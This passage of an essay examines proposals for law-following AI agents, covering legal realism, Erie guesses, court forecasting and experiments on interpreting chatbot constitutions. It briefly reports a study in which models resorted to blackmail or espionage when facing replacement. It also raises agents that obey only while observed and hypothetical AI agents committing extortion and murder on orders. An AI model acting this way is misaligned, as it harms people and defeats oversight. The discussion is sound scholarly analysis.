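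The case for law over ethics requires only that law be more determinate than ethics. That is plausible in general, but in *Van Buren* the ethical question was the easier one. Hardly anyone would defend a police officer who sells searches of a police database, yet the justices divided over whether the statute made this a crime. Disagreement about law can still be worth having, since a free society does not want to punish everything that is wrong. But a developer who wanted an agent in Van Buren's position to behave predictably would have done better to have it follow ethics.

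Legitimacy is also harder to claim when the legal sources leave a question open. If Congress did not choose between two readings of a statute, the agent's preference for one of them probably comes from its training, which the developer controls.

### Crimes on any reading

The two vignettes in the Fordham article avoid this difficulty. In the first, set in 2028, an AI agent working for criminals joins an online chat about cryptocurrency under a false name. It discovers that Kendall, a 16-year-old, has turned $1,000 into more than $100,000. The agent forges compromising pictures of him and threatens to send them to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90% of his holdings. In the second, set in 2032, a president in a difficult re-election campaign orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

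No accepted method of reading the law would make extortion or political murder legal. Most realists limited their thesis mainly to disputes worth litigating, and the illegality of these acts is not in dispute. If a law-following AI had to recognise only law this clear, it could have a definite duty even if the realists were right about everything else.

O'Keefe and colleagues choose core laws because these matter most and because a duty to obey every law might be too burdensome. They do not present this limited scope as an answer to the realists, and an important law can still be unclear. The Fourth Amendment, for example, sets a standard by forbidding "unreasonable" searches. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI investigators who obtain a warrant and then hack into a suspect's devices to collect evidence. Such an agent would often have to decide how far the warrant reached. In the prison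 example, stopping a prisoner's medicine out of spite plainly violates the Constitution. The case would be harder if a warden delayed an expensive treatment because two doctors disagreed about whether the prisoner needed it.

Some of the law is unsettled even in the vignettes. Lawyers dispute whether *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, would protect a president who gave such an order. That dispute does not affect the agents' duty, because the order is unlawful whether or not anyone can prosecute the president. In the extortion story, the agent's use of the chat service breaches the service's terms, according to a footnote. Without the extortion, that agent would be in much the same position as the one at the login page.

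Designers could limit an LFAI to laws that are both clear and important, but law would then add less to ethics, because almost any ethical code already forbids acts such as murder and extortion. A commenter on the 2022 posts similarly argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey a law anyway if the law is obviously good in all circumstances. O'Keefe replied that this does not hold for an AI that is only intent-aligned, because its principal may want it to commit a crime. This is a reason to impose some constraint, but it does not show that law is better than ethical training. Law adds more where it sets clear rules that ethics could not supply, such as filing deadlines and licence requirements, but most of these fall outside the core of important laws.

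Somebody also has to select the core laws. In the same exchange, O'Keefe acknowledged that people might choose them on ethical or legal grounds. If developers choose on ethical grounds, they use their own values to decide which laws are core. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would have Congress choose the laws for government agents, which avoids that problem but leaves private developers to choose for themselves.

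### Old laws and bad laws

Some readers of the 2022 posts doubted that existing law could guide a very capable AI system. One asked what it would do if someone wanted to upload a human mind to a computer. The AI might treat this as murder, a medical procedure, or something no law mentions, depending on how legislators worded statutes meant for other purposes. O'Keefe answered that the AI would have to follow only a chosen set of laws, and that it could wait for people to clarify if it could not tell whether the act was legal.

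The commenter then asked why, with a working system of arbitration, one could not just tell the AI not to do bad things and leave the rest to the arbitrators. This is a fair challenge, because O'Keefe's answer relies on people to settle what the text of the law leaves unclear. Still, when a law is written down, people can often predict how a dispute would be resolved, so fewer disputes need an arbitrator. A written law helps much less with mind uploading, which the legislators never considered.

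The same reader complained about badly written laws, including a ban on psychoactive substances that, taken literally, covered almost every chemical, and loitering laws that the police enforce only against poor homeless people. O'Keefe thought most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. That is probably true, but an agent could follow either the words of a loitering law or the way officials apply it. The realists distrusted "paper rules" because the wording of a law so often differs from how officials apply it.

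O'Keefe also had to explain how the idea differed from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He answered that real law has a much richer record of interpretation, as well as outside authorities to resolve disputes. Llewellyn might have objected that a richer record also gives both sides of a dispute more to cite.

Another commenter pointed out that people can use legal rules to their advantage, as well as obey or break them. If a referendum is valid only above a certain turnout, opponents who expect to lose may stay home to make the result invalid. They break no rule, and an agent that had learned only to avoid violations could exploit rules in the same way.

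### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado makes a related objection, that the 2025 article does not say enough about whether an LFAI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may look for the nearest thing to a forbidden act that the wording still allows. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what a law is for. She thinks this requires moral and social reasoning, so that law alignment turns back into value alignment and the indeterminacy returns.

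This is slightly too strong, because finding a law's purpose is different from choosing one. A judge who thinks drugs should be legal can still work out what legislators wanted a drug law to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this when they write that LFAIs will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand the law.

But a law can have more than one purpose. A hacking statute might exist to keep intruders out, or to let owners control how other people use their computers. The shopping agent has the customer's password and sees only what the customer could see, so it hardly resembles an intruder, but it ignores the shop's wishes. Describing both purposes accurately would not settle which one should prevail.

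Hernandez Delgado's main criticism is that O'Keefe and colleagues describe law as a tractable target for alignment but give no technical reason why an AI system would learn to obey laws more reliably than other constraints. She cites a 2025 study in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated companies. Some models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, and explicitly telling them not to only partly reduced this behavior. Unclear law does not explain the blackmail, since the law against it is among the clearest.

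O'Keefe and colleagues accept that existing techniques cannot guarantee obedience, so they want tests before deployment in high-stakes settings. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent may obey only while it appears to be observed, and calls for continued monitoring and repeated tests.

Those tests would also have to deal with unclear law. O'Keefe and colleagues would require a minimum score for deployment, but examiners can mark an answer right or wrong only if they agree on the right answer. In another study that Hernandez Delgado cites, researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help with overt, easily recognised violations of the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them. If examiners added cases on which good lawyers disagree, they would have to mark one defensible reading as wrong or find a way to score how the agent handles doubt. Without such cases, an agent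 could pass on cases like the two vignettes and then go to work on warrants and medical disputes that the test had left out.

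## Leaving unclear law to the courts

A judge has to decide a properly brought case even when the law is unclear, whereas examiners can drop a test question they disagree about. The judge's decision settles the matter between the parties even if good lawyers still think it wrong. Another possible answer to the realists, then, is that the law need not contain every answer in advance, as long as some institution can supply one.

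Nay relies on this idea when he praises law's "verifiable resolutions". So do O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, when they call law "more easily resolvable" than morality. Law is determinate in this sense because a body with authority can settle what it requires. But an AI agent usually has to act before any court has ruled on what it is about to do, so it can leave unclear law to the courts only by predicting how they would rule.

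### Institutional settlement

Two Harvard law professors, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Legal Process*, a set of teaching materials from 1958. (Henry Hart is not the H.L.A. Hart who described the internal point of view.) They argued that people who live together will disagree about what to do, so a society needs procedures for deciding. When the proper body reaches a decision by the proper procedure, everyone should treat it as binding until somebody properly changes it. Hart and Sacks called this the principle of institutional settlement, and lawyers call their followers the legal process school.

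The school learned from the realists that legal texts often leave judges with a choice, and it asked which institution should make that choice and how. A legislature is well placed to set a speed limit, while a court is better at hearing both sides of a particular dispute. In the school's view, a judge with a choice still had to give the parties what Hart and Sacks called reasoned elaboration, a decision with reasons, consistent with the law's purposes and with how it had been applied before.

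This is a good reason to respect a court's ruling, but a much weaker reason to rely on a forecast of one. The losing side should accept a ruling because it had a chance to present evidence and argument to a judge who had to listen and give reasons. Nobody gets that chance when an agent predicts what the judge would have said.

### The agent's own reading or a forecast

O'Keefe and colleagues end their Fordham article with a research agenda, whose fourth question is how an LFAI should decide whether an action is likely to violate the law. The agent could rely on its own considered judgment, but they worry that an agent reasoning afresh from the legal materials might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and, by acting on them, threaten the stability of the legal order. It might also conclude that the law is truly indeterminate, which would leave it without an answer to act on.

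They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to act as it predicts a court would decide, which ties its conduct to an existing human authority. They cite Holmes's prediction theory in support. They acknowledge that philosophers have criticised it as an account of what law is, but reply that people may still be justified in using it to decide how to act when the law is uncertain. That seems right, since a prediction can guide action without determining the outcome, as a weather forecast does for a farmer.

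The proposal still concedes a lot to the realists. When the law is unclear, an LFAI and an AI henchman, the counterpart of Holmes's bad man, would both consult a forecast of how a court would rule. But if the court would probably find a violation and impose only a trivial fine, the henchman would go ahead, while the LFAI would stop. The LFAI keeps something like the internal point of view, but it accepts as its guide an estimate of how judges will behave.

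### How federal judges guess

Some judges already make forecasts of this kind. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts must apply state law where no federal law governs, as in many disputes between citizens of different states. If the state's highest court has not answered a legal question, the federal judge predicts how it would rule, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". The aim is for litigants to get the same result in federal court as in state court, so that nobody gains by choosing between them.

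A federal judge may even predict that the state court will abandon its own precedent. Mississippi, for example, had an old rule that generally let people sue a manufacturer only if they had dealt with it directly. In 1957 a federal appeals court predicted that the Mississippi Supreme Court would abandon the rule when a suitable case arose, and the state court did so in 1966.

Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, tried to collect every prediction by a federal judge that a state high court would depart from precedent, and found 97. State high courts had later agreed with 46 and rejected 21, and had not ruled on the other 30. Federal judges were therefore right in 69% of the predictions that state high courts had ruled on. The figure does not measure the accuracy of Erie guesses in general, because Clerkin left out predictions that a precedent would stand, and departures are unusually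 hard to foresee. It is still relevant to an LFAI, which would also need forecasts mainly in hard cases.

Clerkin calls the successful predictions "verified" rather than correct. The state courts took about eight years on average to respond, and a lot can change in that time. In 1973 a federal judge in Ohio predicted that the state's supreme court would stop letting railroads use a victim's carelessness to escape liability for certain crossing accidents. An appeals court rejected the prediction. Ten years later the Ohio Supreme Court reached the predicted result, but only after the legislature had changed the law on careless victims generally, so nobody can know what it would have decided in 1973. Most of an agent's forecasts would be even harder to check, because they would concern cases that nobody ever brings.

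American lawyers disagree about whether federal judges should guess how a state's highest court would rule. In May 2025, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts' "Erie Guessing"* that federal judges must follow what a state's highest court has declared, and not "what they imagine the court would say if only given the chance". *Making State Law in Federal Court*, a law review article, argues instead that federal judges should resolve unsettled questions of state law by their own independent judgment, because the instruction to predict is unhelpful and has confused the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues found it worrying for an AI agent to resolve unsettled law by its own judgment.

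### Which influences may count

An agent that predicts how courts will rule could make its predictions come true by improper means. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore would not let an LFAI consider that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury, or persuade the president to issue a pardon. Any of these might change how a case ends, but they don't affect whether the conduct was legal.

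The proposals borrow a parallel from Stephen Sachs, a Harvard law professor. In a 2025 talk, published as Catholic University's *Erie and the Nature of Law transcript*, Sachs said that a federal judge may not base an Erie guess on the knowledge that the state's swing justice "is easily bribed". A federal court in 1920s Chicago also could not ask which party Al Capone preferred, although his preference might well have decided the case in state court. Federal judges also do not try to guess whether the legislature is about to change the law. Sachs concludes that no federal court makes a purely predictive guess.

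These exclusions are plainly right, but the prediction theory cannot justify them. Holmes's bad man wants to know what will happen to him, so a bribe matters to his prediction, because a sheriff enforces a bribed judgment as readily as an honest one until somebody exposes the bribe. To exclude some causes of judicial decisions, an agent needs a separate view of which causes are legal reasons.

The realists were more interested in how honest judges decide than in bribes and threats, which are easier to deal with because they come from outside the judge. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* quotes the economist Andrei Shleifer as saying that common-law judges face "almost no incentives" when they have little hope of promotion and cannot be fired or voted out. If so, their decisions depend largely on their training, sense of fairness, temperament and politics.

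A federal case from Iowa shows how hard it is to say which of these should count. In 1976 a federal trial judge predicted that the Iowa Supreme Court would not apply a state statute, because justices who had already called it unconstitutional or unwise now made up a majority. The federal appeals court disagreed and applied the statute. Four years later the Iowa court struck it down. The trial judge had not expected the court to go that far, but by counting votes he had come closer than the appeals court. Clerkin reports the legal scholar Michael Dorf's objection that predictions based on individual justices undermine the rule of law, because people may come to see law as merely judges' personal preferences.

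It would be strange to make an agent ignore the views that the Iowa justices put in published opinions, or to let its legal duties depend on which party a justice votes for. A judge's general outlook, such as a tendency to read criminal statutes narrowly, falls between these cases, and lawyers will disagree about whether to call it judicial philosophy or politics. The realists doubted that anyone could reliably separate the two, and even the judge may not know which it is.

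In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a neural network on fifteen years of US Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. By his account, it learns the justices' "personalities, preferences, and jurisprudential commitments." Dorf would presumably let an agent consider only some of these, but the model combines them all into a single probability. It was most accurate, at 90%, on cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings. Stiglitz suggests that these cases follow ideological and other regular patterns that the model easily tracks. If he is right, a rule against considering politics would exclude useful information in the cases where forecasting is most accurate.

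Over the whole term that began in October 2024, the model predicted 82% of case outcomes. That figure overstates how well the method would guide conduct. The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of the 56 test cases, so always predicting a reversal would have been right 73% of the time. When Stiglitz retrained the model without the oral arguments, in which the justices question the lawyers, its accuracy fell to 71%. An agent deciding whether to act has no oral argument to read, because there is no lawsuit yet. The model also had difficulty predicting criminal procedure cases, the kind of law an AI investigator would have to predict to work out how far a warrant reaches.

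In some areas, an agent that excluded the judge's personal views would have almost no basis for predicting a ruling. Zach Wolfe, a Texas trial lawyer, describes an example in Five Minute Law's *Can AI Meet the Legal Realist Challenge?* An employer who wants a temporary injunction against a former employee for breaking a promise not to compete must in theory show "irreparable injury". Many Texas cases hold that the broken promise is enough to show it, and many hold that it isn't. Wolfe thinks no coherent rule explains them. In his experience, the trial judge does what he thinks is fair, and whoever appeals will probably lose. A lawyer can give a client useful advice on that basis, but an agent that had to disregard the judge's sense of fairness would have only the conflicting cases to go on.

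### Twelve judges and a panel of three

An example with invented numbers shows what the agent at the login page can learn from a forecast. Suppose the region's federal appeals court has 12 judges. Seven read the hacking statute narrowly, as covering only breaches of technological limits such as passwords. The other five read it broadly, as also covering breaches of a shop's terms of use. Three judges drawn at random hear each appeal and decide it by majority vote.

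There are 220 possible panels of three judges from a pool of 12. All three judges read the statute narrowly in 35 of these panels, and exactly two do in another 105, so the narrow reading wins in 140 panels, or 64%. The figure changes if the agent asks a slightly different question.

| Who decides | Chance of a narrow ruling |
|---|---|
| One of the 12 judges, drawn at random | 58% |
| Three judges, drawn at random | 64% |
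| All 12 judges sitting together | 100% |
| A panel already drawn, with two judges who read the statute broadly | 0% |
| Three judges, drawn at random after a broad reader has replaced a narrow one | 50% |

Every row concerns the same statute and conduct. How a court would rule depends on which court is meant and when it rules. O'Keefe and colleagues write of predicting how an "appropriate" court would rule, which leaves the choice of court open.

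Assigning cases to panels at random is fair, but the draw is not a reason to decide a case either way. If an LFAI may not consider bribes because they have no bearing on legality, it is hard to see why it may consider the draw. It could ignore the draw by predicting how the full court would rule, which is seven votes to five for the narrow reading. But that would make the answer look certain when five of the 12 judges reject it. And if the judges split by the party of the president who appointed them, an agent that had to ignore politics might not be able to tell that the narrow reading had a majority.

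The arithmetic also assumes that each judge votes the same way whoever else is on the panel. Kastellec's *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* develops a model in which a single judge can sway two colleagues from the opposing party, especially when the Supreme Court is on the single judge's side. In the invented court, 175 of the 220 possible panels contain both kinds of reader. If the lone judge won over both colleagues on one in five of these panels, the chance of a narrow ruling would fall from 64% to 60%.

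Even so, the 64% forecast gives the login agent information that the text of the statute did not. If the agent is instructed to avoid whatever a court would probably hold illegal, it logs in. The agent has gained determinacy in the sense of reliable odds, provided the forecast is reliable. But the forecast does not establish which reading of the statute is right. There is still a 36% chance that a panel would find that the agent had entered the site without authorization, and the forecast does not determine how large a chance is acceptable.

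The real agent would also have to guess where a lawsuit would be filed. The customer and the shop may be in different regions, whose judges divide differently on the question, and the shop may be able to choose where to sue. News about a court could also change the forecast. According to Stiglitz, the federal appeals court in Washington began announcing its panels earlier, partly in the hope that more parties would settle. Suppose the invented court did the same in a similar case, and the panel had two judges who read the statute broadly. An agent following its forecast would stop logging in as soon as the panel was announced, before the judges had ruled.

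### Questions that no court will hear

O'Keefe and colleagues think perhaps the most important practical limit is that many legal rules bind the executive branch but are unlikely ever to reach a court in a form that a judge can decide. Federal courts generally need a plaintiff with a concrete injury, and the people injured by a secret programme may not know about it. The agent could imagine a court willing to hear the question, but with no rulings on the subject to forecast from, it would mostly be using its own judgment and attributing the result to a judge.

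Inside the US government, lawyers outside the courts also interpret unclear law. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order declaring that his and the attorney general's interpretations bind executive branch employees in their official duties. O'Keefe and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the question of whether a law requiring government agents to be LFAIs would impermissibly intrude on this power, since the agents might refuse to follow the president's interpretation.

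Either answer creates a serious problem. In the article's vignette, a president orders military AI agents to kill her opponent. If the agents had to accept her lawyers' view of the law, she could get an opinion that the killing was legal before giving the order. If they could reject that view, their training would in practice determine when the president was wrong about the law, and a private company might have done the training. The principle of institutional settlement does not resolve the dispute when two institutions each claim the right to settle it. Some constitutional scholars, known as departmentalists, deny that the courts' interpretations bind the other branches.

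### One ruling for every agent

A ruling by one federal trial judge ordinarily binds the parties but does not bind other judges as precedent. People elsewhere can carry on as before, and another judge may later disagree, which gives appeals courts different answers to compare.

LFAIs could remove this safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single trial judge could change the interpretation of a law for every LFAI at once. People with a lot at stake would put pressure on that judge. Even if every judge resisted the pressure and acted in good faith, one judge's eccentric philosophy or mistake would do far more damage than it does today. The Supreme Court limited trial judges' power to issue nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), but that would not solve the problem, because agents designed to follow the latest ruling would follow it even if the judge had no power to bind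 them.

Under one proposal, a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, would be the first to hear any dispute about the law governing LFAIs. Congress already requires three-judge panels in certain election cases because those cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance. Random selection would stop litigants from choosing a friendly judge.

A panel's other benefits depend on how judges are divided. If one judge in 20 holds an eccentric view, a judge drawn at random has a 5% chance of holding it, but the chance that at least two of three do is below 1%. If the country's trial judges were instead split seven to five, as in the invented court, a panel of three would adopt the majority view about 62% of the time, compared with 58% for one judge. A panel therefore works well against an eccentric judge but does little about a question that divides the profession. Unclear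 law produces many such questions, and every LFAI in the country would then follow a result that another draw of judges might well have reversed.

### Acting before the ruling

Courts are also slow to settle unclear law. In 2009, a federal appeals court made a prediction about Pennsylvania's law on defective products, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court didn't reject it until five years later. In the meantime, federal courts applied one set of principles and state courts applied another. An AI agent advising a manufacturer in those years could have forecast the rulings of both sets of courts perfectly and still not known which forecast to follow.

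Some mistaken forecasts are never corrected. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against an owner named DeWeerth, who was trying to reclaim a stolen painting, because it predicted that New York's highest court would require such owners to have searched diligently for their property. The New York court rejected that requirement a few years later. DeWeerth asked the federal court to reopen her case, but it refused because it wanted closed cases to stay closed. By Clerkin's account, she would ultimately have won if she had sued in state court.

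O'Keefe and colleagues expect LFAIs to consult human lawyers in hard cases. This may catch errors, but a lawyer can offer only another prediction of how a court would rule. A federal judge who doubts an Erie guess can often get an answer by sending the question to the state's highest court. An AI agent has no such procedure, and federal courts do not give opinions on conduct that nobody is disputing. Some agencies do something close to this, such as the US tax authority, which will rule on certain transactions before a taxpayer carries them out. A similar office could answer questions from the developers of AI agents, although the agency, rather than a court, would then be settling the law.

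### Disputes that never arise

Courts can settle only the disputes that people bring to them, and people bring fewer when they can predict the rulings well. Stiglitz counts this partly as a benefit, because people who can foresee a ruling can obey it without a trial or settle early. But they may also stop bringing cases that look hopeless under existing law, and courts need some of those cases to reconsider that law. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule the precedent for segregation. A model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted that he would lose.

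Stiglitz thinks courts can manage the problem by controlling what they disclose, such as when they announce a panel or whether they name the author of an opinion. This would make forecasts less accurate, and therefore less useful as a guide for LFAIs.

Agents that act on forecasts would create a further bias. If an agent wrongly predicts that an action is legal and goes ahead, the injured party may sue, and a court can correct the mistake. If it wrongly predicts that the action is illegal, it refuses, which leaves nothing to sue over, so the mistake can last indefinitely. Suppose the 12 judges were split seven to five in favour of the broad reading, and the forecast therefore went against the login agent. If every shopping agent stayed away from sites whose terms forbid automated access, the shops would benefit from the broad reading without ever having to defend it in court.

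O'Keefe and colleagues partly anticipate this. They think an LFAI should probably sometimes be capable of taking actions that it predicts may be unlawful, at least for some laws, partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. An LFAI could also help people challenge a law without breaking it, since asking a court to overrule a precedent is legal. The parents in *Brown* did not have to commit a crime to bring their case. But the question about the shop's terms of use will probably reach a court only after someone's agent has logged in.

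## Interpretive canons, precedent and clearer drafting

An AI system that has to act before a court has ruled could at least read the law as courts do. Judges follow precedent, apply canons of construction and publish reasons that other lawyers can check. If these methods rule out enough readings, a system that used them would have less discretion.

Kolt and colleagues rely on this possibility in their survey of legal alignment. They grant that law, like all instructions in ordinary language, is often "complicated, indeterminate, and contested", but think legal systems offer "at least partial solutions". One is what H.L.A. Hart called secondary rules, which govern how a society makes, changes and applies its other rules. Another is reasoning from precedent. The last is interpretive method, which includes canons and general theories. Textualists, for example, hold judges to the ordinary meaning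 of the words, while purposivists ask what the legislature was trying to achieve.

Secondary rules are most useful when two texts conflict. The US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law, so an agent that finds a contradiction between them knows which to follow. But in *Van Buren* everyone agreed on which statute applied and disagreed about what it meant. In disputes like that one, an agent has to rely on precedent and interpretive method, and researchers have tried both on language models.

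### Training a model on written rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies the rules that developers write for chatbots, which raise many of the same problems as statutes. It concentrates on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models with a written list of principles called a constitution.

The training has two stages. In the first, developers prompt a model with harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each response using a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the original model rewrites the response. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, this new model produces pairs of responses, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle. These choices supply the reward for further training.

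A model therefore interprets the constitution twice before any customer uses the chatbot, once as critic and once as judge. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", it might count only physical injury as harm in one case and include hurt feelings or a damaged reputation in the next. Nothing like an appeals court corrects the inconsistency, so the chatbot learns from both interpretations.

He and his colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 plays a lift operator bound by Asimov's Three Laws, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger has reported a deadly virus outbreak and a government order to stay indoors. A couple then get in and ask for the lobby. GPT-4 shut them in the lift for their own safety and was still keeping the doors closed 16 hours into the story, when one of them was crying. Locking people up is also a harm, and GPT-4's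 own output included this point, so the rule supported letting them out too.

### Disagreement in bits

To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues ask several interpreters whether a response complies with a rule and calculate the Shannon entropy of their answers, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the interpreters answer yes, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

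The score is zero when all interpreters agree. If ten interpreters split five to five, each half of the formula contributes 0.5, for a total of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. A nine-to-one split gives 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. The general formula in the paper omits the base of the logarithm, but the scores run from 0 to 1, which for yes-or-no answers means base 2.

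The measure gives nine yes votes the same score as nine no votes. It measures determinacy in the sense of agreement among readers, not whether their answer is right.

The main experiment used five openly available language models as interpreters: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's original 2023 constitution, since revised. For test material, they filtered conversations by length and randomly drew 5,000 English ones from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

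Without guidance on interpretation, the models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations tested. The rule that produced the most disagreement required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The panel did not reach a unanimous verdict on that rule 94% of the time.

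### One canon at a time

The first remedy keeps the rule's wording and instructs every model how to read it. He and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions, based on canons collected by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner. The one called Narrow tells the model to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at any wider aim. Broad tells it to serve the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the literal text. Negative Implication treats anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded. Surplus Meaning requires every word to add something, and Harmonization favours readings that make the parts of a rule compatible.

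To save on computing costs, the researchers tested these instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

| What the response must do | No canon | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) |
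| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (Broad and Harmonization) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (Harmonization) |

Nearly every canon reduced disagreement on nearly every rule, which is a meaningful result for an intervention that takes so little effort. But much disagreement remained. The best average disagreement score in the experiment was 0.40. Since no split among five models scores above 0.97, this means that at least one model dissented in about two out of five conversations or more.

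No canon worked well on every rule. Negative Implication was the most effective on two rules and the least effective on the rule about assumptions. For the rule about humanity's benefit, He and colleagues found that only Surplus Meaning removed more disagreement where the models had been divided than it created where they had been unanimous.

They also argue that, in theory, narrowing the set of permitted strategies cannot raise entropy because interpreters have fewer to choose from. This is not true in general. If nine of ten strategies lead to yes and one leads to no, entropy is 0.47 bits. If a developer then permits only the strategy that leads to no and one that leads to yes, entropy rises to 1 bit. Agreement is certain only if everyone uses the same strategy and applies it in the same way.

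Some of the disagreement may have little to do with canons. The five models disagreed most on the equality rule. Yet when a single Qwen model applied all 12 instructions to that rule in a separate test, its verdicts barely changed, with an entropy of at most 0.029. A likely explanation is that the five models differed over whether the rule applied at all, since most people who ask a chatbot for help with a recipe do not expect it to affirm universal equality.

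### Redrafting the rule

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule until different methods of interpreting it give the same verdict. Legislatures and agencies do this when they amend an unclear statute or issue detailed regulations under it. American courts can also strike down a law that is too vague, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies.

He and colleagues used one Qwen model as the judge, with the 12 canons standing in for 12 interpreters, and a smaller Qwen model as the drafter. They tried two ways of drafting. In one, they gave the drafter three conversations that had caused disagreement, and it proposed ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the gains became negligible. In the other, they trained the drafter by reinforcement learning,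 with a reward based mostly on agreement between the 12 interpretations and partly on closeness to the original wording.

They again chose five rules, this time the ones on which the canons disagreed most. For all five, the best revisions that kept the original meaning reduced average entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.1. For the rule about long-term risks to humanity, it fell from 0.337 to 0.016.

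The revisions explain some of this agreement. The original rule on torture said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new one says that a response must not "promote or condone" them. A chatbot's answer to a request to fix a spreadsheet does nothing to oppose torture, so a judge could doubt whether it complies with the first version, though it obviously complies with the second. The revised rules on privacy and freedom of thought also replaced a duty to respect something with a ban on violating it. This is a sensible drafting technique, but a ban requires less of the chatbot than the duty did.

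Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. A majority thought the selected versions mostly preserved it, although they were far from unanimous on the torture rule. The prompt-based method did worse, turning the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that each response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme" that teaches good behaviour. The drafter was looking for wording that different readers would apply the same way, and readers can easily agree on whether a response includes a song.

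He and colleagues accept that rules can be applied consistently without matching what the rulemaker intended. They measured only verdicts on existing conversations and did not train a chatbot on the new rules, so how the rules would affect its behaviour is unknown.

Legal alignment also limits what a developer can do through clearer drafting, because it can rewrite its own constitution overnight but not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An agent that must obey the law as enacted benefits from clearer drafting only when a legislature or an agency supplies it.

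### Past decisions as a guide

Precedent clarifies a rule without changing its text. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) illustrates this with H.L.A. Hart's example of a town rule against vehicles in the park. The word "vehicle" has a settled core, which includes cars, and an uncertain fringe, which might include bicycles, prams or a military truck mounted as a memorial. At the fringe, Hart thought, the wording doesn't settle the case and a judge has to use discretion. Each decision then gives later judges a settled case to reason from. Once a court has allowed bicycles and banned mopeds, a lawyer can make a reasonable guess about electric scooters.

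Hart concedes the realists' point about the first case at the fringe but expects the problem to shrink with each later case. Caputo adds the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people can agree on the outcome of a case while disagreeing about the reason for it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports the same advantage for AI, since a group that cannot agree on what a principle means may still agree about particular examples.

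Caputo proposes that when members of the public vote on principles for an AI system, a language model should generate examples of each principle in use. People would mark the examples that fit their understanding, and developers would train on the results. He had not tested the idea, and he notes that a model might produce mostly typical examples. That would be a serious weakness, because typical examples cover the settled core, where the meaning of a word like "vehicle" needs the least clarification.

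In an experiment for *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people and language models to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and to rate the toxicity of social media posts as two demographic groups would. Some decision-makers worked from written guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases most similar in wording to the new one and marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The system then derived the decision from the cases they had marked as precedents.

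The precedents worked much better than the guidelines in four of the five groups. Accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 points for language models. The exception was the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour and moderators tend to be lenient in doubtful cases. More recent work, such as *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), trains models on examples of good and bad safety decisions as well as on written codes.

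Accuracy here meant matching the community's decisions or the group's ratings of the posts. Chen and Zhang therefore had a standard outside the interpreters, which He and colleagues lacked. But that standard is a record of what a group does, so the experiment shows that precedents help to predict a group's decisions, much as Oliphant's sorting of cases helped to predict those of courts.

The precedents also improved accuracy only when the system held people to the ones they had picked. Chen and Zhang asked their human participants to make a second decision, for which they read the same cases but did not have to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines.

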